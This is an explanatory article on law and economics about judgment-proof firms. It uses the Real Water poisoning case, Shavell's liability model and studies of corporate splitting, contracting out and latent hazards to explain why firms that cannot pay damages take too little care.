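# Judgment-proof firms and corporate restructuring to escape product liability

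## What it means for a firm to be judgment-proof

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages for which a court may hold it liable. Lawyers care about this because injured people then go without compensation, while economists care mainly because a firm that can lose only what it has may spend less on preventing injuries. Some firms are judgment-proof because they are small, and others because their owners have put the dangerous work into a company with few assets.

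The companies behind Real Water, a Las Vegas brand, processed tap water with chemicals and sold it across the American Southwest as a health drink. They recalled it in March 2021, after customers had suffered liver damage, and filed for bankruptcy that August. The three companies declared their assets in broad ranges (FreightWaves, *Trucking, logistics firms rocked by bottled water producer's bankruptcy*), which add up to between $2.1 million and $20.5 million. Juries then awarded victims $228 million in October 2023, and $130 million, almost $3.1 billion and $5.2 billion in three trials in 2024 (ABC News, *Nevada jury hands $5.2 billion verdict against Vegas company*).

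Most of that money is punitive damages, which a jury adds to punish the defendant. The part meant to compensate the victims was about $29 million in the February 2024 case, CourtroomCast's *Myles Hunwardsen v. Affinitylifestyles.com, Inc.* (2024), about $94 million in the June case, CourtroomCast's *Wren v. Affinitylifestyles.com, et al.* (2024), and about $230 million in the October one, or roughly $353 million together. On the other side of the ledger, one group of insurers has put $21.06 million before a federal court, as an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada in *Ohio Security Insurance Company v. Affinitylifestyles.com, Inc.* (2026) records. Another insurer, Great American, has offered $2 million, as Romero (2025) reported in *Great American seeks court order to split Real Water insurance payout*. Add the companies' assets at the very top of the declared range,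 pretend that they owed nobody else, and the victims would get about 12 cents for each dollar of compensation in those three verdicts. (The sum is rough. A third insurer is in court over the same injuries, and there are more victims too: the plaintiffs' lawyers announced a further multi-billion-dollar verdict for more than 60 people in *Eglet, Kemp and Parker Win Multi-Billion-Dollar Verdict Against Real Water*, on PR Newswire (2025).)

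The firm that made the water could not come close to paying for the harm it caused. The victims did reach confidential settlements with retailers and makers of testing meters, according to Fortune's *Nevada jury awards $130M to 5 people who suffered liver damage* (2024).

The standard definition comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which applies the term to any party that cannot pay some portion of the losses for which it is liable. Shavell noted that some writers reserve the term for parties with no assets. The wider definition is more useful, and under it, whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on how large the loss is relative to what it can pay. A hotel may be able to compensate a guest who falls on the stairs but not pay for a fire that kills fifty people. Shavell's examples include mass consumption of spoiled food and drugs with adverse side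 effects, which he thought could exhaust the assets of even large enterprises.

### What victims can collect

Nearly all the known money in the Real Water case is insurance money, so the terms of the policies matter a great deal. Great American's policy covered injuries between February 2018 and February 2019. It paid up to $1 million per occurrence and $2 million in total, however many people claimed, according to Romero's summary of the insurer's complaint. Costco and several distributors also asked for cover under the policy, so the victims have to share it with companies that can afford their own lawyers. Atain sold a policy with the same limits to Happy Dayze, a company facing a wrongful-death suit over the herbal drug kratom, according to a court opinion on FindLaw. Two policies are too few to establish what is typical, but with limits like these, a few serious injuries can quickly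 use up the cover that a small seller of a risky product buys.

Collecting the money also takes time. Great American first tried to settle through the trustee who runs the bankruptcy, but the bankruptcy court refused in October 2024, ruling that it had no jurisdiction over the policy proceeds. The insurer then turned to interpleader, in which the holder of a disputed sum hands it to a court and asks the judge to divide it. According to the law firm Bressler (2026), a federal judge in March 2026 let two related suits by other insurers of Real Water go on, though she called the insurers' years of delay "unreasonable".

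An insurer may also owe nothing. In February 2026 a Delaware court ruled for a group of insurers that had refused to defend Meta against thousands of lawsuits over harm to children from its social media platforms, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits* (2026). Meta can pay its own lawyers, but a small firm in the same position would lose most of what its victims could hope to collect. Occasionally an insurer ends up owing more than the policy limit because it handled a claim in bad faith. The Nevada court's order of May 2026 left such claims open against Real Water's insurers without deciding their merits.

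Limited liability protects a company's owners, who can lose what they put into the company but not their houses or other savings. They don't have to put in much. Shavell observed in 1986 that American state laws typically set no minimum capital for a new corporation, and that Kentucky had abolished even a $1,000 floor. A court can still make owners pay the company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Limited liability also covers people only as owners, so victims can sue a manager who personally did something wrong. Victims did sue Real Water's executives, but Fortune reported that its founder has declared bankruptcy too.

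The owner of a company is often another company, and limited liability protects it in the same way. A parent (the company that owns) and a subsidiary (the company it owns) are legally separate persons with separate debts. Someone who wins a judgment against the subsidiary has no claim on the parent's factories or bank accounts, unless the parent was itself at fault or a judge pierces the veil. The same is true of sister companies under one owner. For example, the bankruptcy court treated the Real Water brand as three companies, each with its own list of assets and creditors.

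A company may have pledged the assets it does own to lenders. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with security over particular property are paid first from that property. The costs of the bankruptcy and some favored debts, such as certain wages and taxes, come next. Ordinary unsecured creditors share what is left, and owners come last. People injured by a product are usually unsecured creditors, so a firm with a $10 million plant and a $9 million loan against it has only about $1 million available for their claims.

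Bondoro's summary of *Lurin Real Estate Holdings XXI* shows how much the ranking of creditors can matter, though the debtor was a property company with no injured customers. A lender with a $47.2 million claim bid $41.1 million of that debt, in place of cash, for nearly all the company's assets except its lawsuits. The general unsecured creditors got a trust holding $50,000, some money left over from legal fees, and the right to pursue the lawsuits.

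Real Water's founder stated in the bankruptcy petition that nothing would be left for unsecured creditors after administrative fees. FreightWaves reported that these creditors included trucking and logistics firms, one of which was owed nearly $38,000. The law gives such a firm the same priority as a customer with liver failure, even though the firm chose to give credit and could have asked for cash in advance, while the customer never agreed to lend the company anything.

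### How liability is supposed to deter

Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. For products, the harm must come from a defect. Under negligence, a firm must pay only if it failed to take the care that the law requires.

The economic case for both rules rests on a sum that Shavell (2005) set out in *Liability for Accidents*. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The total expected cost to everyone is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care minimizes this total. Suppose contaminated water would do $1 million of harm, and a $30,000 testing program cuts the chance of that harm from 10 percent to 5 percent. The program is worth buying because it reduces expected harm by $50,000, which is more than it costs.

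A firm under strict liability will buy a $30,000 testing program that cuts its expected damages from $100,000 to $50,000, because its total expected cost falls to $80,000. A firm under negligence will also buy the program if courts treat it as the required level of care, because the firm then avoids liability altogether. In that respect, negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive to test.

The rules have different effects on how much water the firm sells, which economists call its activity level. Even careful bottling leaves $50,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability the firm must recover that sum in its price, so the price reflects the water's full cost and people buy less of it. Under negligence a careful firm never pays the $50,000, so it charges too little and sells too much.

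All of this assumes that the firm would pay the million. Shavell dropped that assumption in a 1986 article, reasoning that an injurer with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as a liability of $30,000.

### Three ways to end up unable to pay

Most small firms are small for reasons unrelated to avoiding liability. A new bottler with one plant and a bank loan may never have considered lawsuits, but its incentive to take care is still weak because it has little to lose compared with the harm it could cause. A law against evasive corporate structures would not strengthen that incentive, because the firm has no such structure.

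Other owners arrange the shortage of assets in advance. They might put the plant, the trucks and the brand into one company, and have a second company with almost no property lease them and sell the water. A parent might fund its subsidiary with a secured loan instead of share capital, which puts the parent ahead of any future victims in bankruptcy. These steps are generally lawful when nobody has yet been hurt, and they often have an innocent explanation. They affect how much care a firm takes in much the same way as simply being small does. But owners choose these arrangements, and might choose differently if the law made them less attractive.

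Other firms try to avoid paying after they learn of the harm. The owners may pay themselves a large dividend or sell the good assets to a relative for less than they are worth. Creditors can undo such a deal as a fraudulent transfer if its purpose was to defeat their claims, or if it left the company insolvent without fair value in return. A company can also move the claims instead of the assets. In the Texas two-step, it splits itself so that one part takes the injury claims into bankruptcy. Because the careless act has already happened, these maneuvers determine who gets the money. They can affect safety only if firms anticipate using them, since a firm that expects to shed its claims later has less reason to be careful now.

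Outsiders often cannot tell from a balance sheet which of these histories a firm has. Real Water consisted of three companies, but that does not show why its owners set it up that way, since businesses also form separate companies to suit a tax rule or to open in another state. One would need to know when the owners set up each company, what they then knew about the danger, and whether each company had enough money for its business.

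### When a firm could pay and liability still fails

Rich firms cause avoidable harm too, and it is a mistake to blame every failure of deterrence on empty pockets.

Often nobody traces the harm to its source. A company that dumps waste at night and gets caught one time in four expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage it does. Shavell's 2005 survey gives the usual remedy, which is to multiply the damages in the cases victims win, here by four, so that the company's expected payment equals the harm. But this can make a solvent firm judgment-proof. A company with $15 million can pay for $10 million of harm, but not the $40 million it would owe after multiplication. The remedy also does nothing to deter a firm that is already judgment-proof. Similarly, the $5 billion in punitive damages against Real Water could not have deterred its owners any more than a much smaller award that the company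 was also unable to pay.

Victims may know who hurt them and still not sue. In one of the survey's examples, each victim loses $100 and a lawsuit would cost $200. No one sues, so the injurer doesn't take a $1 precaution that would have cut the risk of harm from 100 percent to 1 percent.

Proof of causation is another obstacle. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If a chemical causes 30 percent of the cases of some cancer, and no test can distinguish those cases from the rest, its maker may never pay for any of them, even if it has the money. Some courts have instead made each firm pay in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the harm, often using its market share as an estimate.

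Delay matters because managers make a company's decisions. Asbestos diseases typically appear decades after exposure, when the managers who decided on the safeguards have retired. Even if the company could pay every claim, those managers would have had little reason to worry about it. Delay can also leave the company unable to pay, since it gives owners many years to take money out.

Sometimes a firm does not know its product is dangerous. Real Water's lawyers conceded liability in the June 2024 trial but argued that standard water tests do not detect hydrazine, the rocket-fuel chemical in the bottles. If that is right, the company's limited assets may have had little to do with the poisoning, although a firm with more to lose would have had more reason to find out what was in its water. Federal investigators, however, alleged that staff had not properly cleaned the tanks.

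### What each kind of evidence can show

No single case can settle how Real Water's owners would have behaved with $500 million at stake. Bankruptcy records are good evidence of what victims received and of who moved which assets and when, but poor evidence of whether being unable to pay made a firm less careful, because they contain no comparison with a similar firm that could pay.

Researchers can check whether small firms multiply in industries where liability is heavy, but cheap labor or a fashion for subcontracting would produce the same pattern. A court ruling that suddenly changes who must pay provides better evidence, because researchers can compare the firms it affects with those it doesn't. In laboratory games, the experimenter sets how much each player can lose, so the cause of any change in behavior is fairly clear, but there is considerable doubt about whether company directors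 would behave the same way.

Most of the statistical work concerns pollution and workplace hazards. Products differ because their victims are often customers, who can refuse to buy, while the neighbors of a chemical plant have no dealings with it. Shavell's survey explains that if buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, they pay less for the dangerous ones, and firms take proper care even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk, a firm gains nothing by being safer than its rivals, and without liability it takes no care. If they underestimate the risk, they also buy too much. Workers fall somewhere in between, since they may know something of the danger and many states require their employers to carry insurance for injuries at work. Findings about polluters therefore apply best to products whose danger buyers cannot see, such as Real Water, which its customers believed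 was healthier than tap water.

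## Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care, and why owners may split it

Intuitively, a firm spends less on preventing harm if it could never pay for all of that harm. Economists have used the accident model in Shavell's 1986 article, which others have since amended, to study harder questions: how much less the firm spends, whether a different liability rule would help, and how much owners gain by making the firm small on purpose.

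### Shavell's model

Shavell assumed that a single injurer can cause an accident and that the victims can do nothing to prevent it. The injurer knows the harm *h* and how much spending *x* on care lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident. Each additional dollar of care lowers that probability by less than the one before. The injurer's assets *y* are smaller than *h*, and the analysis starts with an injurer who has no insurance. Nobody escapes a lawsuit in this model, so any failure of strict liability comes only from the injurer's lack of assets.

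The level of care that is best for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. At that level, the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar, so 1 + *p′(x)h* = 0. Here *p′(x)*, the change in the probability of an accident per extra dollar of care, is negative because care makes accidents less likely.

An injurer that can lose at most *y* and cares only about average outcomes instead minimizes *x + p(x)y*. It stops spending on care when 1 + *p′(x)y* = 0, a condition restated in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002). A one-point drop in the chance of an accident is worth one percent of *h* to society but only one percent of *y* to the injurer, so the injurer stops sooner. The fewer assets it has, the less care it takes, and Shavell proved that below some level of assets it takes none.

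The same shortage also distorts the decision whether to carry on the activity. Society gains only if the activity's benefit exceeds the cost of proper care plus the harm that remains, but the injurer goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds the cost of its own care plus *p(x)y*. In Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility itself has only $100 million to lose.

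### A plant that could do $100 million of harm

Suppose an accident at a plant would cause $100 million of harm, and the plant's owner can choose among three levels of care. The table gives the yearly cost of each level in millions of dollars, first to society and then, under strict liability, to firms with different assets. A firm's cost is its spending on care plus the probability of an accident times what the firm would lose in one.

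| Care | Spending | Yearly risk | Cost to society | Firm with $15m | Firm with $50m | Firm with $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Moderate | 1 | 5% | 6 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 6 |
| High | 3 | 2% | 5 | 3.3 | 4 | 5 |

High care is best for society, and a firm with $100 million in assets chooses it. A firm with $50 million chooses moderate care, and a firm with $15 million takes no care. Moderate care costs $1 million and lowers the risk by five percentage points, so a firm gains from it only if five percent of its assets is more than $1 million, which means assets above $20 million. Moving from moderate to high care costs another $2 million and lowers the risk by three more points, so a firm gains from it only if its assets are above about $67 million.

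A firm can therefore have somewhat less than the full $100 million and still take full care. How much it needs depends on how much safety the last dollars spent on care add. If high care cost $3.5 million instead of $3 million, it would still be best for society, but a firm would choose it only if it had more than $83 million.

In the same example, limited assets also affect whether the plant runs at all. An owner with $15 million at stake would run a plant that earns $2 million a year before care and damages, because the owner's expected loss is only $1.5 million. The plant costs society $10 million a year, or $5 million with high care, both more than it earns, so it should not run.

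### What negligence changes

If the rule is instead negligence and the legal standard is high care, a firm that takes high care owes nothing. A firm that takes only moderate care saves $2 million but has a five percent chance of losing everything it owns. Once its assets exceed $40 million, the expected loss is greater than the saving, so the firm takes high care.

Full care costs the same $2 million under strict liability, but it lowers the firm's chance of having to pay only from five percent to two percent, while under negligence it lowers that chance to zero. A firm with $50 million therefore takes full care under negligence but only moderate care under strict liability. Shavell proved that firms always begin to comply with a negligence standard at a level of assets below the harm they could cause, and that there is always a range of assets in which negligence leads to full care and strict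 liability does not. In the example, a firm with less than $40 million is negligent and behaves as it would under strict liability, taking moderate care down to $20 million and none below that.

Negligence has an advantage over strict liability only if a careless firm has to pay for every accident. Victims who sue for negligence usually also have to show that proper care would have prevented the accident. High care would reduce the risk from five percent to two percent, so two in five of the accidents under moderate care would have happened even with high care. If courts could identify those accidents, a firm taking moderate care would face only a three percent chance of paying. It would again need $67 million for high care to be worthwhile, and negligence would do no better than strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, whose model includes this causation requirement, found that negligence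 can leave society worse off than strict liability under some conditions.

A negligence rule also leads to too much activity. A complying firm ignores the remaining $2 million of expected harm, so it will run a plant that earns $4 million a year but costs society $5 million. Rich firms do this too, so a legislature that adopts negligence to make poor firms take more care has to accept too much activity from all firms.

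### Why the firm does not simply buy insurance

Insurance could give a small firm the means to pay, but having few assets also gives the firm less reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 buys full cover for a liability of $100,000, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would otherwise never have to bear. In the plant example, a firm with $15 million that buys full cover at a fair price and takes high care pays $5 million a year for the insurance and care. Without insurance, its expected cost is $1.5 million.

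In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about average outcomes never buys liability insurance. A firm that dislikes risk also buys none if its assets are below a critical level. Above that level, it buys full cover if the insurer can observe its care and set the premium accordingly. It then takes the right amount of care, because carelessness would raise its premium. If the insurer can't observe its care, the firm buys only partial cover and generally doesn't take the right amount of care. Making insurance compulsory overcomes firms' reluctance to buy it, but doesn't help insurers observe their care.

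### Ten plants in one company, or in ten

So far the firm's assets have been fixed, but owners can choose them. Suppose one company owns ten of these plants and has $150 million. It can pay for an accident at any plant, so it chooses high care at all of them. Care and expected damages cost it $5 million a year per plant, or $50 million in total.

Now suppose the owners turn each plant into a separate company with $15 million. No money has left the business, but the victims of an accident can now reach only a tenth of it. Each company takes no care and expects to lose $1.5 million a year. The owners' total annual cost falls from $50 million to $15 million, while society's doubles from $50 million to $100 million. The owners save $35 million a year, and the victims, who used to be fully compensated, now bear $85 million a year in uncompensated harm.

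(These figures ignore the possibility of several accidents in one year. If accidents at the ten plants are independent of each other, allowing for it lowers the undivided company's expected cost only to about $4.9 million per plant, and high care is still its cheapest choice.)

Splitting also costs money. Ten companies need ten sets of accounts, and lenders may charge more for a loan to a single plant. But the owners in the example still gain as long as these costs stay below $3.5 million per plant. The law could remove that gain by making shareholders pay. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, explain why it generally hasn't. People widely accept that limited liability encourages excessive risk, but they conventionally assume that this is necessary for raising capital efficiently.

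For products, the gain from splitting depends on the kind of defect. If the danger is that one factory contaminates a batch, the example applies directly, because an accident at one factory does not affect the others. But if all ten factories make a product with the same dangerous design, the defect injures customers of all ten, and each small company loses its $15 million in the same year. The victims can still reach the whole $150 million. To save money, owners would have to separate the dangerous product from the safe ones or from the company's valuable assets.

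### Could such a firm be too careful?

Shavell treated care as effort that leaves the injurer's assets intact, such as driving attentively, mainly to keep the mathematics simple. But much of the care that firms take costs money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care costs money, a firm that might go bankrupt may take either too little care or too much under strict liability.

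His reasoning was that victims cannot collect money the firm has already spent on safety. Suppose a firm owns an $8 million plant and $2 million in cash, and an accident would do $10 million of harm. If it spends $1 million on care, the chance of an accident is 50 percent. Spending a second million would lower the chance to 41 percent, which prevents only $900,000 of expected harm, so the extra spending is not worthwhile for society. But the firm can lose only what it has left, so it compares a 50 percent chance of losing $9 million with a 41 percent chance of losing $8 million. Including the spending on care, its expected cost is $5.5 million in the first case and $5.28 million in the second, so it spends the second million.

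Miceli and Segerson describe this as a subsidy. If an accident would take a dollar from the firm anyway, spending that dollar on care costs the firm only one dollar minus the probability of an accident. The victims bear the rest of the cost because less money is left to compensate them.

Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, replied that sensible owners would never leave the cash in the firm. They can spend the first million on care and pay themselves the second as a dividend, which puts it out of the victims' reach. Only the $8 million plant is then at risk, and the owners' expected cost is $5 million, less than the $5.28 million they would face if the firm spent both millions on care. Once a dividend is possible, each dollar of care costs the owners a full dollar, and Shavell's result holds again. A firm that pays out its profits also has less to lose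 in an accident, so it takes less care than one that keeps them.

Their second objection applies even if the firm pays no dividends. Beard's result requires the firm to fix its level of care for some period in advance and to have almost enough money to pay for the harm. If *p* is the chance of an accident during that period and *h* is the harm, the firm's wealth must lie between (1 − *p*)*h* and *h*. For the plant with high care, which has a two percent yearly risk, the range is $98 million to $100 million. If the managers review safety every month instead of every year, the range shrinks to less than $200,000 wide, and if they can adjust care continuously, it disappears.

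The reply does not cover every firm. Van 't Veld and colleagues limited it to firms financed entirely by shareholders. They conceded that a firm can also take too much care when it buys safety equipment on credit and the lender's terms don't depend on how much it buys, because the lender then bears part of the cost if the firm goes bankrupt. A firm may also need its cash for wages or expansion. Still, Beard's effect is large only when accidents are likely. The hazards that worry people most are usually rare and would cost far more than the firm could pay, so for those, too little care is much more likely than too much.

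Miceli and Segerson found a stranger reason for spending on care, which is that it can leave a firm with too little money to be worth suing. If a firm with $1 million spends $600,000 on safety, and a trial would cost each side $200,000, the trial costs would equal the $400,000 the firm has left, so no victim would gain by suing. But paying the owners a $600,000 dividend would protect the firm equally well, and they would keep the money.

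Beard also shows that an injurer's expected cost rises with its assets, but at a falling rate, because richer injurers take more care and so have fewer accidents. Owners can therefore save money by dividing assets unevenly among their companies. In the plant example, two one-plant companies with $30 million each have combined expected costs of $5 million. If the owners move $20 million from one to the other, the poorer company stops taking care, and the total falls to $4.5 million.

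### Care that makes accidents smaller

The precautions in these examples all make accidents less likely. Others, such as lifeboats on a ship, limit the damage once an accident has begun. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, showed that judgment-proof firms neglect the second kind much more severely than the first.

Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and a ten percent chance of an accident that does 120 of harm. If carelessness doubles the chance of an accident, the expected harm rises from 12 to 24, and the firm's own expected loss doubles from 10 to 20. But if carelessness instead doubles the size of the harm, from 120 to 240, the firm's expected loss stays at 10, because the smaller accident would already take all its assets.

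A firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it therefore spends nothing on limiting the damage. Beard's subsidy can't change that, because a precaution that saves the firm no money isn't worth buying even at a discount. Under strict liability, the firm takes either the right amount of this kind of care or none.

A firm may skip a worthwhile precaution even when it could pay for all the harm that would remain with the precaution in place. Suppose there is a five percent chance of a fire that would do $100 million of harm, and a $1 million sprinkler system would reduce the harm to $40 million. A firm with $50 million could pay for the smaller fire in full. With sprinklers, its expected cost is $1 million plus five percent of $40 million, or $3 million in total. Without them, it is five percent of $50 million, or $2.5 million. The firm does better without sprinklers because it would pay for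 only half the harm from the larger fire. Under strict liability, it would buy the sprinklers only if it had more than $60 million in assets.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest found that a firm able to buy both kinds of precaution may give up on limiting the damage and then spend more than the right amount on preventing accidents, since an accident would now cost it everything. This can happen without Beard's subsidy, even to firms that would have remained solvent if they had taken both precautions properly. A ship owner, for example, might buy an excellent radar and no lifeboats. An inspector who judged the owner by its total spending on safety, or by how seldom its ships sank, would rate it highly despite the missing lifeboats.

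Negligence works well here if the court's standard covers the right precaution. If the law requires sprinklers, the firm can spend $1 million and owe nothing, or go without them and face a 5 percent chance of losing all its assets. It will comply even if those assets are only $20 million. In *Judgment proofness under four different precaution technologies* (2005), Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest also recommend negligence for both kinds of care, though the best measure of damages differs between them.

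Makers of consumer products can reduce both the likelihood of harm and its extent. A water bottler can test its water to make contamination less likely, and it can track its batches and recall bad ones quickly so that fewer people fall ill. The theory suggests that a thinly capitalized bottler would neglect tracking most, since its own loss is the same whether fifty people fall ill or five hundred.

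### When the whole industry adjusts

In the ten-plant example, somebody decided to split a company. Van ’t Veld and colleagues showed that an industry can end up with small, thinly capitalized firms even if nobody makes such a decision.

In their model, firms of any size can enter or leave the industry, and competition pushes the price down until investors earn only a normal return. A firm's size is its number of units of capital, *k*, each of which costs one dollar and produces one unit of output. Each unit causes accidents at a yearly rate *q*, so a firm twice as big has twice as many accidents. Let *r* be the normal return, *s* the spending on safety per unit, and *ℓ(k)* the average loss to a firm of size *k* when an accident happens, which can't exceed what the firm is worth. The price must then cover a cost per unit of

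*r + s + qℓ(k)*.

Without liability or economies of scale, a unit costs the same to produce in a firm of any size. Liability adds the last term, which is smaller for small firms because they have less to lose. Unit costs then rise with firm size until the firm can pay for the worst possible accident, and stay level beyond that. The smallest firms have the lowest costs, so only they survive in the long run. In the plant example, a one-plant company with $15 million has to recover $1.5 million a year from its customers for care and damages, while the ten-plant company has to recover $5 million per plant. The larger company therefore loses its customers, even if its managers are responsible.

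New firms with low liability costs could explain the growth of small firms after liability rises, even if no large firm has changed its structure. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins instead took such growth in hazardous industries as a sign that large firms were getting rid of dangerous work.

Economies of scale can reverse the outcome, because small firms have no advantage in any particular accident. If an accident does $100 million of harm, the ten-plant company pays all of it, or $10 million per plant. The one-plant company loses its whole $15 million, which is more per plant. Its costs are lower only because it has far fewer accidents than a company with ten plants.

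If the ten-plant company could run its plants so well that it had no more accidents in total than a company with one, it would have the advantage. Van ’t Veld and colleagues turned this into a condition. For a given amount of safety spending per unit, the accident rate per unit must fall at least in proportion to the firm's size:

(∂*q*/∂*k*)(*k*/*q*) ≤ −1.

If a one percent increase in firm size lowers the accident rate per unit by at least about one percent, liability favors large firms, whatever the mix of small and large accidents. Imposing liability then makes society better off, as long as the industry stays competitive. Weaker economies of scale may also be enough in a particular industry.

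If the condition fails, liability might still help, because even small firms take some notice of it, but it might also do harm. In the worst case, no amount of spending makes the activity safer and customers buy the same quantity at any price. Liability then only replaces efficient large firms with small ones whose production costs are higher. Van ’t Veld and colleagues call imposing liability in these conditions a high-stakes gamble, because a slight change in the size of likely accidents can turn a gain into a loss.

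The condition is very demanding, and the evidence suggests that real industries rarely meet it. In American construction in 1994, there were 7.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers at establishments with up to ten workers, 14.4 at those with 50 to 249, and 4.3 at those with at least 1,000. The smallest establishments were therefore safer than medium-sized ones, which is the opposite of what the condition requires. An older study of the metals industry found an injury rate almost 20 times higher at establishments with 50 to 99 workers than at those with 2,500 or more. Even that difference is too small to meet the condition, because the larger establishments had at least 25 times as many workers. These data are weak evidence because they leave out what each firm spent on safety and cover everyday injuries, while the model is about accidents big enough to bankrupt a firm.

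A firm protected from competition has more to lose than a competitive firm, so it has more reason to take care. But van ’t Veld and colleagues proved that a firm with market power never both charges the right price and takes full care. It takes full care only if it is rich enough, which requires charging too high a price. At the right price, the owners could afford to pay for accidents and still earn a normal return, but they do better by taking less care and letting the company go bankrupt.

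### When the contractor's carelessness comes back

A company can also hire a small independent firm to do its dangerous work. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, argued that economists had overlooked a cost of doing this. A contractor that can't pay damages takes less care, so it has more accidents, and the company that hired it may bear some of the liability.

In his example, a job is worth 100, or nothing if there is an accident, which does 1,000 of harm. Low care costs 2 and leaves a two percent risk of an accident, while high care costs 10 and leaves a one percent risk. A company that can pay in full does best with high care, for an expected profit of 79. A contractor with assets of only 500 would take low care, and because it would pay for only about half of the harm, the two firms' joint expected profit rises to 86. Contracting out is therefore more profitable if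 the hiring company never has to pay.

If there is a probability *q* that a court will make the hiring company pay whatever the contractor can't, their joint profit falls to 86 − 10*q*. (This *q* is unrelated to the accident rate above.) Once *q* exceeds 0.7, the company does better to keep the work in-house. It could encourage care by tying the contractor's pay to the care the contractor takes, but Brooks assumed that the company can't observe this. It could also pay a bonus for a year without accidents, but in his example a large enough bonus would cost more than the company gains by contracting out.

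Brooks then doubled the harm to 2,000, and the point at which contracting out stops being profitable fell from 0.7 to about 0.57. He concluded that for any given chance of having to pay, greater liability leads to less contracting out. His own numbers don't support so general a claim. If *q* is 0.3, contracting out adds 4 to the joint profit when the harm is 1,000 and 8 when it is 2,000, so greater liability makes it more attractive. Greater liability makes contracting out less attractive only when *q* is above one half. The contractor has twice as many accidents as the hiring company would have had, so the company escapes some of the liability only if it pays for fewer than half of them. Brooks's argument is therefore strong only where courts usually trace harm back to the company that ordered the work.

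Brooks described several ways in which liability can return to American oil companies that hire others to ship their oil. Florida made the owners of an oil cargo liable for cleanup costs that the ship's owner didn't pay. Courts can also hold a company responsible for a contractor that it controls, and in one case against Standard Oil the evidence of control was largely that the company had given its contractor safety manuals. Supervising a contractor's safety may therefore increase a company's own liability, which gives it a reason to supervise less. One federal appeals court was willing to treat a contractor's lack of money as a form of incompetence for which the hiring company could be liable, until it reversed itself in 1993. A company may also suffer if the public knows whose oil was on the ship. Brooks developed the theory to explain why major oil companies kept shipping their own oil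 after their liability rose.

Sellers of consumer products may find it particularly hard to distance themselves from a contractor, because their names are on the label or the shop. In the Real Water case, retailers and the makers of testing meters paid settlements even though the bottler was an independent company.

Unlike Brooks's contractor, a subsidiary has a parent that can usually see how much care it takes and tell it to take more. In the example of ten companies with $15 million each, a court might let one company's victims reach the money in the other nine. If the chance of this is above about six percent, the owners do best to order moderate care. If it is above about 61 percent, they do best to order high care. Merging the companies again would never save the owners money, because even if a court were certain to ignore the split, they would be no worse off than before they divided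 the business. The threat of piercing the corporate veil can therefore restore care without discouraging owners from splitting the firm.

### What latency adds

In all these models, the firm faces liability as soon as the harm occurs. With a latent hazard, it may not face liability for decades, so its choice of care depends on what it expects to own by then. Suppose a one-plant company has $100 million today, but its owners plan to pay out the profits and let the plant wear out, so that only $15 million will be left when the injuries appear. High care would be worthwhile if the full $100 million were at risk, but the company will take none because only $15 million is.

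Latency is a problem because owners can decline to set money aside for future claims, and for many years no victim is in a position to object. This is separate from the fact that money due in the future costs less today. At five percent interest, a company can cover a $100 million bill due in 25 years by setting aside about $30 million now, and a company that does so has taken the whole harm into account.

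Latent hazards also let harm accumulate. An explosion reveals the danger at once, and the company can fix it. But a company whose product causes illness slowly may sell it for twenty years before anyone falls ill, and people harmed by all twenty years of sales must then claim against whatever assets the company has left. A large company that could easily have paid for one year's harm may be judgment-proof by the time the claims arrive.

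Small companies gain even more from the delay. In van ’t Veld and colleagues’ model, a small firm at least loses its plant when an accident happens. With a latent hazard, a firm can enter the industry, sell its product for ten years, pay out its earnings and close before the first lawsuit. Its expected liability may then be close to zero, which gives it a bigger cost advantage over a company that stays in business than the $3.5 million per plant in the example.

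Delay has a less certain effect on a company that hires contractors. The company gets no early warning from a contractor's accident record, and after several decades victims may be unable to prove who did the work. Both make contracting out more tempting. But if the contractor has closed by the time people fall ill, the company that hired it may be the only solvent defendant left, which gives the victims' lawyers a strong reason to try to hold it liable.

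## Studies of small firms entering hazardous industries

In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large American manufacturer, handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company called Life Sciences Products. Two former Allied employees owned and ran the company, and were to buy their raw materials from Allied and sell the pesticide back to it. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic in the neighborhood. In 1975 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the plant had to be demolished and fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which the company, then worth $32, never paid.

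*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) cites the case as an example of a company passing dangerous work to a smaller one that cannot pay damages. The case is weak evidence on its own, because Allied was also illegally discharging Kepone and might not have run the plant any better, and because one case doesn't show how common the practice is. But if many companies did what Allied did, the number of small companies in dangerous industries should have grown once liability rose. Economists have looked for that pattern in national statistics.

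### Ringleb and Wiggins on workplace disease

The best-known study is Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. It covers hazards that cause disease long after exposure and lead to very large damages when the disease appears. The size of the damages gives a company a strong reason to avoid paying, and the delay gives it many ways to do so. Ringleb and Wiggins concentrated on vertical divestiture, in which a company stops carrying out a dangerous step of its production and leaves it to another firm.

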